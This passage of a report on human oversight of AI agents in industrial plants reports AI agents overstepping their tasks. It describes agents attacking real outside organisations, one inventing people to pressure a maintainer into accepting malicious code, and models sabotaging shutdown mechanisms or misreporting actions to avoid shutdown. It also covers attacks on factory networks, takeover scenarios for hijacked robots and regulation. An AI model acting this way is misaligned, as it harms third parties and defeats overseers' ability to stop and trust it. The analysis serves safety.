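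- Keep access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to send commands.

The second recommendation addresses an obvious gap in the test. Of the 142 agents that could read data from a controller, 141 could also change some data. The laboratory controllers were deliberately open to such changes, so the figure does not describe a typical plant, but operators can easily check whether their own controllers are equally open.

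The third is probably the most important for catastrophic risk, because it can work even if the intruder understands the plant perfectly. Obscurity and scarce expertise protect a plant only while attackers lack knowledge, and its operators cannot check how much attackers know.

### A robot arm in a laboratory

In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published a broader test, which included the break-in that PLCBench left out. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives in an isolated copy of a factory network. In the last one they took control of a robot arm and moved it. One run went from the edge of the network to the control systems in just over 16 minutes, and a security team might not have finished investigating its first alert by then.

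The firm has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI security products, including one that Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* presents as an answer to fast attacks. The arm did move, so the test is still good evidence that such an attack is possible, but it does not show how often one would succeed against a well-defended plant.

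The test required the models to pause for a person's approval before any physical action, and they did. That checkpoint made the experiment safer, but a real attacker would leave it out. Some protections on the equipment also worked for a while. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. According to Pogorelec, the models often found another route when blocked, so protecting one motor does not secure the rest of the factory.

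### Agents that acted outside their tests

In both laboratory tests, people told the agents to attack. In the incidents of July 2026, agents assigned to solve cybersecurity challenges acted against outside organisations that were not meant to be targets.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). No human approver could have kept up. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences. OpenAI said that earlier models had met the same barrier in its test environment and given up, so the barrier's record with those models was a poor guide to how it would perform against a more capable one.

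Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its agents had reached the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to IST, one agent recognised that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead.

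That mistake could be dangerous around machinery. Engineers will often test agents on simulated plants before letting them control real ones, and a good simulation is hard to tell apart from a real plant. If someone leaves a test system connected to real controllers, an agent that thinks it is in a simulation could move real equipment. Physically disconnecting the test system from the plant would prevent this, but instructions to the agent would not if they contained the same error.

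The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and most of these actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out as the OpenAI agents had. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

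The agents were trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its task to do so, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people or act on outside systems. AISI does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real, and warns that the incident does not show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

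The rate of misbehaviour was about one run in 12 in AISI's review and one in 23,500 in Anthropic's. The tests, models and definitions of misbehaviour differed, so a plant cannot use either figure to estimate how often its own agent would go beyond its task.

### The maintainer who refused

In the most serious AISI case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the narrow margin between failure and success depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

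This was a full human checkpoint, and it worked even though no one had designed it to restrain AI agents. The maintainer could examine the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description. The code could not enter the project until someone approved it, so doing nothing was safe. An operator facing rising pressure has a harder job, because doing nothing lets the accident happen.

Several people who each examine a change may catch more errors than one person, but the invented supporters added no independent review because one agent controlled them all. An agent could use the same trick on a plant supervisor who asks a colleague for a second opinion by text message. The trick would be much harder if the supervisor spoke to the colleague in person or called a number the supervisor already had.

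A single refusal, like the two shutdowns in Saudi Arabia, is weak evidence of how reliable the check is. An agent can also try the same approach on many projects, and it needs only one careless reviewer to succeed.

AISI's own monitoring was slower than the maintainer to catch the problem. General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and is tightening limits on internet access. In a plant, an hour might be enough to deal with an intruder who is still exploring the network, but it would be far too long once the intruder had begun to overheat a vessel.

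### No public case of physical harm

None of these agents damaged machinery or injured anyone. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI agent causing physical harm through industrial equipment.

A few attacks have come closer to reaching machinery. In November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026) adds that there was no major disruption. The victims' names are not public. Breaking into an operator's systems does not necessarily mean reaching its machinery.

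In Mexico, an unidentified person used commercial AI models in a series of intrusions into government organisations. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the targets included a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The AI helped with work that used to require a specialist, picking out a possible route to the utility's control systems. Pogorelec reports that investigators found no evidence that the attacker reached those systems.

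The absence of a public case is only modestly reassuring, because agents capable of this kind of attack are recent and a victim may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent sent a command. Staff at the Polish heating plant erased logs that investigators needed while getting its turbine running again. When logs are lost this way, even a thorough investigation might not establish whether a person or an AI agent stopped the turbine.

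## What the rules ask of people who oversee AI in industrial plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published together on 3 December 2025, recommends, among other things, that plants log an AI agent under its own identity so that investigators can more easily tell its commands from a person's. This guidance is voluntary, but there are also binding rules, mainly in European AI and machinery law and in American workplace law. To prevent an accident, a human overseer needs information that does not come through the AI, enough time, and the power to act, but few of the rules ensure all three.

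### The December 2025 guidance

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models can invent plausible but false data, and an operator who believes it may run the plant in an unsafe condition. According to the agencies, plants typically use simpler predictive models close to the equipment and language models on the business side, where the language models may work on data exported from the control network.

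For AI in general, the agencies advise plants to limit active control without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They don't forbid such control or set a threshold for it, so a plant whose AI moves valves without approval, as at Yokkaichi, could still claim to follow the advice.

They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. This limits their own remedy of keeping a person in the loop, because someone who learns of a problem too late cannot prevent the accident. They suggest using safety thresholds or separate sensors to create points at which a person must step in, but this helps only where the process is slow enough for a person to respond.

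The agencies prefer that the control network send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access inwards. An AI that only receives data cannot send commands, so a plant that followed this advice strictly would use AI only as an adviser. Google's cooling AI sends its settings from the cloud, so it needs the kind of inward access that the agencies want plants to avoid. Yokogawa's newest system doesn't need such access because its AI runs inside the controller.

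Every process that uses AI should also be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. A plant may need this fallback even when its AI works properly. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Worldwide access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A plant that depended on either model would have needed another way to run in the meantime.

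The guidance is strongest on giving staff information that is independent of the AI. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses, much as Hagerott wanted the staff at Natanz to do. The agencies also advise buyers to specify when operators can switch off AI features in a supplier's product. They say little about how much time an operator needs or who may overrule the AI.

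### Later advice on agents

In May 2026, six agencies from five of the same countries published stricter advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this would rule out letting a language model run a hazardous process. But the document is about agents in ordinary IT environments, so a plant manager could argue that it does not cover control systems.

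Its examples still apply to plants. An agent whose goal is to keep a computer system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts, and another might misreport its actions to avoid a shutdown. An agent with a production target would have a similar reason to postpone a safety test that interrupts production.

The agencies want a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to have a person review and approve agents' actions. Neither recommendation solves the problem that an approver may see only the command and the agent's explanation.

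### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk.

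The Act's strongest provisions therefore concern the overseer's power to act, but even these leave gaps. Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. A company could name a night-shift operator as overseer and still require the operator to call a manager before pressing the stop button.

Article 14 does not expressly require a source of information separate from the AI. A supplier might try to satisfy it with a dashboard that uses the same sensors as the agent, which would put the overseer in the same position as the operators at Natanz. Being aware of automation bias would not give the overseer another reading to check. The article also doesn't require that overseers have a minimum amount of time to respond. If an overseer needs ten minutes to understand a problem and the process allows two, a stop button won't help, even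 if it works instantly.

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in his study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. As Perez summarises it, such policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. This may be too pessimistic for industrial plants, where operators often have alarms, written procedures and physical controls, but it does fit an overseer who only watches an agent's reports.

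The law is also unsettled for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act never defines "agent", although its definition of an AI system covers agents. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. An agent that kept learning on site could have this problem.

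### Which systems the Act covers

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not on the list, although an accident there could kill many people. AI that serves as a safety component in their pressure equipment may instead come under the Act's rules for regulated products.

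In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component. AI now counts as one if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes like optimisation, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The exception will be hard to apply. Suppose an agent runs a boiler at a district heating plant to save fuel, and the boiler has the same protection as the steam-heated vessel in the earlier example. If the agent's error overheats the boiler, the safety system and relief valve together prevent a burst 9,999 times out of 10,000. It is unclear from the definition whether an error "endangers" anyone when other layers will probably prevent the harm. If courts take those layers into account, the oversight rules will not apply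 to many agents in well-protected plants. If they don't, the rules will cover most agents that control hazardous equipment.

The same regulation postponed the rules for critical infrastructure by 16 months. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The EU Machinery Regulation starts to apply, including its rules on self-learning safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to critical infrastructure (originally 2 August 2026) |
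| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in products such as pressure equipment, and matching requirements must apply to machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

Systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A private water company could install an AI system in 2029 without meeting Article 14 if the supplier first sold that model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed it. Suppliers of language models usually replace them within months, so their products may lose the exemption quickly. But a supplier might keep an outdated model in service to avoid the new duties.

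### Machines that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2023, applies more to machines such as industrial robots than to a refinery as a whole. A machine whose control system has "self-evolving" behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the machine's safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, which must remain available for a year.

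If machine learning performs the safety function itself, an independent body must assess it before sale. It is less clear how the rule's term "self-evolving" applies to a model that stopped learning before it was installed.

These rules do not depend much on the overseer's attention. If engineers enforce a robot's movement limit outside the learning software, the limit works even if no one notices that the robot has started to behave oddly.

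The July 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under each law. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Until those apply, a new robot must comply with the Machinery Regulation's limits on self-evolving behaviour, but its maker does not have to meet the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

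### Independence as a requirement

The most important rule on AI agents in refineries and chemical plants may be IEC 61511, although it was not written for AI agents. This standard, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main one for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It is not a law, but regulators in the United States and Britain treat it as good engineering practice, so a plant that does not follow it has to justify its alternative.

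The standard requires the safety system to be separate from normal control, and independent enough that normal control cannot compromise it. The only exception is when the normal control system is built to the same safety standard. That would be very difficult if the system included a language model, because designers would have to show in advance how reliably the system behaves. In practice, a plant that lets an agent run normal control has to keep the agent away from the safety logic.

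Designers must also assess whether one fault could disable several protection layers. Since its 2016 edition, the standard has required a security risk assessment of the safety system. It also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final safety devices without going through the safety system's logic. The stop button at Buncefield was on a computer screen, and nobody had connected it. A wired button that staff test regularly lets an overseer operate the final safety devices, and neither the agent nor an intruder can disable it through the network.

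The standard's automatic layers act in time even if the overseer never notices the danger, though it does not give the overseer much more information. Its weak point is that engineers must judge how much separation is enough, since they may connect the two systems as long as the connection doesn't compromise safety. The Saudi attack showed that separate controllers are not enough, so the assessment should also cover any indirect route from the agent to the safety logic.

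### Who may shut a plant down

American federal rules assign emergency shutdown in hazardous chemical plants to "qualified operators". Perez explains that the employee best placed to see the danger may have only the right to refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. A worker who smells gas can then leave the area while the unit keeps running.

In August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe and kept the unit running while they looked for the source. The corroded pipe then ruptured. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, a vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped, and about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment.

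California then changed its rules for refineries. Since October 2017, according to Perez, employers have had to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown for process safety reasons, and let the unit's qualified operator order one. An employee who has information about a hazard no longer needs the authority to shut the unit down, only a way to tell the operator. The operator can also judge whether a partial shutdown would be safer than a complete one.

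The rule covers only refineries in California, and an operator with the authority to shut down a unit may still hesitate to do so. The rule also depends on each unit having a qualified operator in charge. If a refinery let an agent run a unit, it would presumably still need a person in that role with enough practice to know when to shut the unit down.

Authority also does little to help operators who misread the danger. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, signalled high pressure. The staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and four workers died when it escaped. An agent that had learned from the plant's history could have made the same mistake, because the familiar explanation had usually been right.

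Government powers to stop a plant are slower. Federal workplace inspectors have no power to shut a plant themselves, even when workers' lives are in immediate danger. Only a court can order that, at the request of the Secretary of Labor. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impractical. In Europe, the Seveso Directive on major accident hazards requires governments to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers are too slow to stop a runaway reaction, but regulators could use them beforehand, for example against a site where an agent can disable the safety system.

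Newer AI rules do not fill the gap. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. The omissions on evidence and restarting matter for plants. The Saudi refinery restarted with intruders still in its network, and staff at the Polish heating plant erased logs to restart.

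### Why a safe stop may take several steps

Perez calls stopping a process plant a "sequenced shutdown", because an abrupt halt can release the heat, pressure or chemicals that the running process controls. In a reactor whose contents produce their own heat, for example, operators might first stop the feed, then keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then lower the pressure. Cutting all the power at once would stop the cooling. When an American court halts work because of an imminent danger, it must therefore let the employer stop it in a "safe and orderly manner".

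A railway disaster shows what can go wrong when people stop one part of a system without knowing what else depends on it. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes had been applied to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. They apparently did not know that the engine was holding the train. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

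Stopping an AI agent does not necessarily stop the plant it controls. If someone stops the agent halfway through a shutdown, it may already have reduced the cooling while the feed is still running. Perez adds that a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. The plant's operators therefore have to decide in advance what takes over and how to cancel outstanding commands. Google's data centres have a simple version of this, in which the ordinary automatic rules gradually take over. Article 14's phrase "in a safe state" applies to the agent's halt and does not specify how the plant itself should reach a safe state.

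The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. In experiments that Perez reviews, some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests of models from 2025, and the rate of resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. Both rates are too high for a plant to rely on telling the agent to allow a shutdown. Cutting the agent's network connection or cancelling its access rights would be more dependable, if the agent cannot restore them.

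Agents can also obey the wrong person. In another case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A plant could prevent this by checking the identity of anyone who sends a stop command, but the check might delay a genuine emergency stop. A physical button in the control room avoids most of the conflict because it works immediately for anyone there and can't be pressed remotely.

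### Cost, delay and false shutdowns

Companies complain that the rules cost too much and arrive before anyone knows how to comply. EU lawmakers partly agreed, citing late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected as reasons for the postponement. It is reasonable not to hold a supplier to requirements that nobody has yet turned into workable tests. But companies can install agents during the delay, and because existing models are exempt, some of those agents may never have to comply.

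Human approval also takes staff time, which is why Google's operators wanted to stop carrying out recommendations by hand. It can make a plant less safe if an agent has found the right response to a fault but has to wait for approval. These objections are strongest for frequent, small adjustments within fixed limits, and much weaker for rare decisions such as changing an operating limit, where an hour's delay usually does little harm. In its summary of the December guidance, NSA (2025) makes a similar distinction, calling for a person in the loop for "critical decisions".

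Operators also worry about false shutdowns, which lose production and can themselves be dangerous. The December guidance acknowledges that false AI alarms may cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. It advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

That comparison is necessary but not sufficient. Let *q* be the chance that a shutdown recommendation is correct, *h* the chance of an accident if the danger is real and nobody stops the plant, and *s* the chance that shutting down and restarting causes an equally bad accident. If a timely stop prevents the original accident, stopping reduces the risk when

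*q* × *h* > *s*

Suppose an AI monitor on the steam-heated vessel recommends a needless shutdown once a month, while a real dangerous fault occurs once in ten years. There are then 120 false recommendations for each correct one, so *q* is 1 in 121. With the safety system and relief valve in good order, *h* is 1 in 10,000, and ignoring a recommendation carries a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million. If a shutdown and restart cause an accident once in 100,000 times, stopping is about 12 times as dangerous as carrying on. (The figures are illustrative.)

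If the safety system is disabled, only the relief valve is left, *h* rises to 1 in 100, and ignoring the same recommendation carries a risk of about 1 in 12,000. Stopping is then about eight times safer than carrying on, although the monitor is no more accurate. An operator who receives a recommendation therefore needs to know, from a source that the agent cannot alter, whether the safety system still works.

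## One fault in many machines: RAND's robot scenario and the limits of physical harm

A single site can cause a catastrophe if it holds enough poison, fuel or water. In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people. Few sites hold that much, but smaller failures can kill as many people if they happen together. In August 1975 about 60 dams failed in Henan province, China, after a typhoon, and about 26,000 people drowned, according to an official count.

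The storm hit all the dams at once, which is a common-cause failure. Water from broken dams also overwhelmed others downstream, which is a cascade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against confusing the two, since systems can fail at the same moment without one causing another to fail. Cutting every connection between two plants prevents a cascade, but both can still fail if they run the same faulty software.

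AI agents could make common-cause failures more likely. If a hundred plants use the same model, they share its blind spots and may all receive a bad update in the same week.

### A hundred sites

Suppose each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more sites fail in the same year is

P(10 or more) = Σ<sub>k=10</sub><sup>100</sup> C(100, *k*) × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>100−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.00000008

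or about 8 in 100 million. Now suppose that a single shared fault decides what happens at every site, so that either all of them fail or none does:

| In one year | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed sites | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one site fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 8 in 100 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

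The expected number of deaths is the same because averages add up whether or not the failures are independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki also point out. A regulator who looked only at the average would therefore miss the difference in catastrophic risk. If each failure kills two people, it takes 25 failures at once to reach 50 deaths. Independent failures will practically never do that, while the shared fault has a 1% chance each year of killing 200. The real toll would probably be higher, because repair crews and spare parts run short when many sites need them at the same time.

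Even if only a tenth of each site's risk comes from the shared fault, the chance of ten or more failures in a year is still about 0.1%, roughly 13,000 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

A shared fault also makes a good safety record less informative. A hundred sites that run for ten years without a failure have 1,000 site-years of experience. If failures are independent, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3% a year. If all failures would come from one shared fault, the sites have in effect run a single test for ten years, and the record rules out only rates above about 30% a year. A company that sells the same agent to many plants could truthfully advertise the 1,000 site-years and still know very little about the risk of a shared failure, which is the failure that matters most.

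Using several suppliers helps only if each has few enough sites. If four systems each run 25 sites and each has a 1% chance of a shared fault, the chance of losing all 100 sites falls to one in 100 million. But the chance of losing at least 25 rises from 1% to almost 4%, and at two deaths per site, losing 25 is already a catastrophe. With ten systems of ten sites each, three systems would have to fail in the same event to cause a catastrophe. The chance of that is about one in 9,000 even if we count separate failures in the same year.

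### Why RAND worries about robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to robots, including self-driving cars and drones. Millions of robots are already in use, and the number is growing. Each one is a computer that someone might hack, and the more a robot can do, the more harm it can cause if misused.

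Their main worry is the combination of such robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform any intellectual task that a human can. An adversary with AGI might find a weakness common to many robots, take them over together and give them instructions that they could carry out intelligently. The adversary could be a state, a criminal group or a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Robots that can move freely and have skilful hands and enough computing power to run such an AI on board would be "one software update or hack away" from serving it.

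Parts of this scenario are already real. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots, which many machines may share. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 2026) described flaws that could let strangers take over a humanoid robot, a military-style robot dog and other people's robot vacuum cleaners. Some of the flaws had no fix yet, but the article called the practical risk to most British households small. Nobody has shown that an attacker could direct large numbers of different robots towards one goal, a step that would turn many weak machines into a national threat.

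If it did happen, governments might struggle to stop the machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played members of the US National Security Council facing such a crisis. Players in every exercise wanted to shut down affected systems but thought the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and many of the manufacturers would be abroad. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. A two-hour exercise with an invented crisis can't measure what a government could do, but the players included people who had held senior posts in the agencies that would have to respond.

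### Remedies that can become shared faults

Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they do not think that most robots need drastic rules. They write that existing security practices could mitigate the risks if properly applied. That condition is demanding, and in two cases people did not follow good practice that already existed. The attackers who disrupted American waterworks in July 2026 seem to have chosen poorly protected devices, and in Saudi Arabia a correctly set key would have protected each safety controller.

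Their general principle is to give a robot only the abilities that its job requires, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less than a hijacked humanoid. They also suggest specific rules:

- limit the speed, strength and range of movement of robots that work near people
- use narrow AI, trained for one task, in robot controllers, and keep AGI out of them
- install updates only while the robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station
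- give authorised people a secure radio link for steering a robot away from danger
- make a failing robot avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go to a safe place and stop

Limits on strength and movement are the most dependable of these if the motors themselves impose them. A robot too weak to turn a large valve stays too weak no matter who controls it. An attacker who replaces the robot's software may remove any limits set there.

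Some of the other rules could create a new common cause of failure. A wired charging station stops a stranger from sending an update over the air, but if the manufacturer's own update is malicious, every robot will install it the next time it charges. Updating 1% of the robots first and waiting a few weeks before updating the rest would catch a fault that appears quickly, but not one designed to appear later. Anyone who steals the authority to use the radio link could also command every robot that obeys it.

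For the most capable machines, Vermeer and colleagues consider outright bans, such as one on armed, AGI-controlled robots in civilian use. They admit that bans would be hard to agree on and enforce, and that any broad restriction may have an economic cost. People would buy these robots for the same mobility and skill that would make them dangerous if hijacked.

### Whether people fail independently

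Human operators fail only partly independently of one another, because they learn from the same courses, follow procedures from the same manufacturers and rely on the same few contractors. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island both cut back the emergency cooling because they had learned to worry about the same water level. If operators did fail independently, replacing them with copies of one model would look much worse.

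But those two mistakes happened 18 months apart. The same false belief was present at both plants, but it mattered only once a relief valve had stuck open, which happened at different times. For many sites to fail on the same day, they need a common trigger as well as a common weakness. A bad software update can supply both by introducing a fault everywhere and setting it off at a chosen time. An attacker can also trigger human mistakes at many sites at once, for example by sending the same false instruction to a hundred control rooms, but people would take longer to act on it than software would, and some would call a colleague first.

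Human operators also vary in ways that copies of a program usually don't. Some ignore a procedure out of carelessness and others because they know their own plant. This variation causes many small accidents but makes it less likely that everyone will make the same mistake at once.

Buying AI from different developers may restore less of this variety than a buyer expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that ordinary routine can also erode the independence of safeguards inside AI companies. Plants that start with different methods could lose their independence in a similar way if they gradually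 copy whichever is cheapest.

### People who can say no

Human operators can also refuse an order they understand. The best-known person to reject a system's warning is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. Satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

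Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but his superiors might also have doubted the warning, and he was not refusing an order to fire. His case is mainly evidence that a person can recognise a fault that a system's designers did not foresee. A program that required confirmation from radar would have reached the same answer, but only if someone had thought to include that requirement.

Refusals of actual orders have a mixed record, and one refusal does little if the person giving the order can easily find someone else. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament. Members of the elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. But in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, the army replaced him and the troops went in.

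Many people obey even when they could safely decline. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion sent to murder the Jews of Józefów, Poland, in 1942. Its commander offered to excuse men who felt unable to take part. About a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at once, and the battalion killed around 1,500 people. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 men gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts because a researcher told them to continue. In a later version, two people working for Milgram posed as participants and refused first, and only 4 of the 40 real participants gave the maximum shock.

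Two experiments with nurses are closer to conditions in a control room. Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum labeled dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one set out to give it. Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the test with a drag the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. A plant that wants its operators to refuse bad orders should therefore ensure that they understand the process and do not work alone. Automation tends to make both harder, since the remaining operators get less practice and have fewer colleagues.

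Even rare refusals can matter when an order needs many people. If each person refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people refuses is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *r* at 5%, the chance of at least one refusal is 64% for 20 people, 23% for five and 5% for one. This calculation overstates the protection where refusers are easy to replace and understates it where one refusal encourages others, as in the later version of Milgram's experiment. Each extra person could also warn the authorities without openly refusing.

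Several writers fear what could happen if machines replace soldiers and officials. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that autonomous weapons would let dictators attack their own people without worrying that their troops might turn on them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the argument to officials. Leaders who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, but they might no longer need them if loyal AI systems could do the work of the army and the civil service. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was more hopeful in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because fear and anger would not affect them, and that designers could make them refuse unlawful orders.

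Arkin's point also applies to plants. A model that always refused to disable a safety system would be more reliable than most night-shift operators. But its refusals would be as correlated across sites as its mistakes. Someone who obtains a copy of the model can try thousands of wordings in private until one works, and the same wording will probably work at every site that runs that model. Whoever controls the model's training can also remove the refusal. An attacker can't practise like this on the operators of a hundred plants, since any of them might report the first attempt.

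### What limits the harm

No command can release more energy or poison than a site contains. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed this up in the title of a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. The Bhopal factory made methyl isocyanate only to turn it into something else, so it did not need to store so much. A smaller stock would have reduced the possible death toll whether an operator, an intruder or an AI agent caused the leak.

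By this measure, most robots are not very dangerous in themselves. The petrol that escaped at Buncefield held about as much energy as a million humanoid robot batteries of two kilowatt-hours each. Cars and large drones are a partial exception because they are fast and heavy. The greater danger comes from what a robot can reach. A humanoid that does maintenance at a refinery can open a hand valve or turn a key switch, and plants have relied on those devices because nobody could operate them remotely. A company that uses robots for this work loses a barrier that may not appear in its safety analysis.

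Differences between sites also limit the damage. Two waterworks may have different pumps, controllers and pipes, so an attacker who has learned to damage one still has much to learn about the other. This protection weakens as companies standardise their equipment and AI agents get better at working out unfamiliar controllers. Passive barriers, such as a wall around a tank or a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount, give more lasting protection. Software cannot move the wall or enlarge the pump, so a software fault cannot disable these barriers at 100 sites at once. Passive barriers can still share a design error, as at Buncefield, where several of the enclosures around the tanks leaked because their joints lacked the same kind of seal.

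### What robots can do, and at what price

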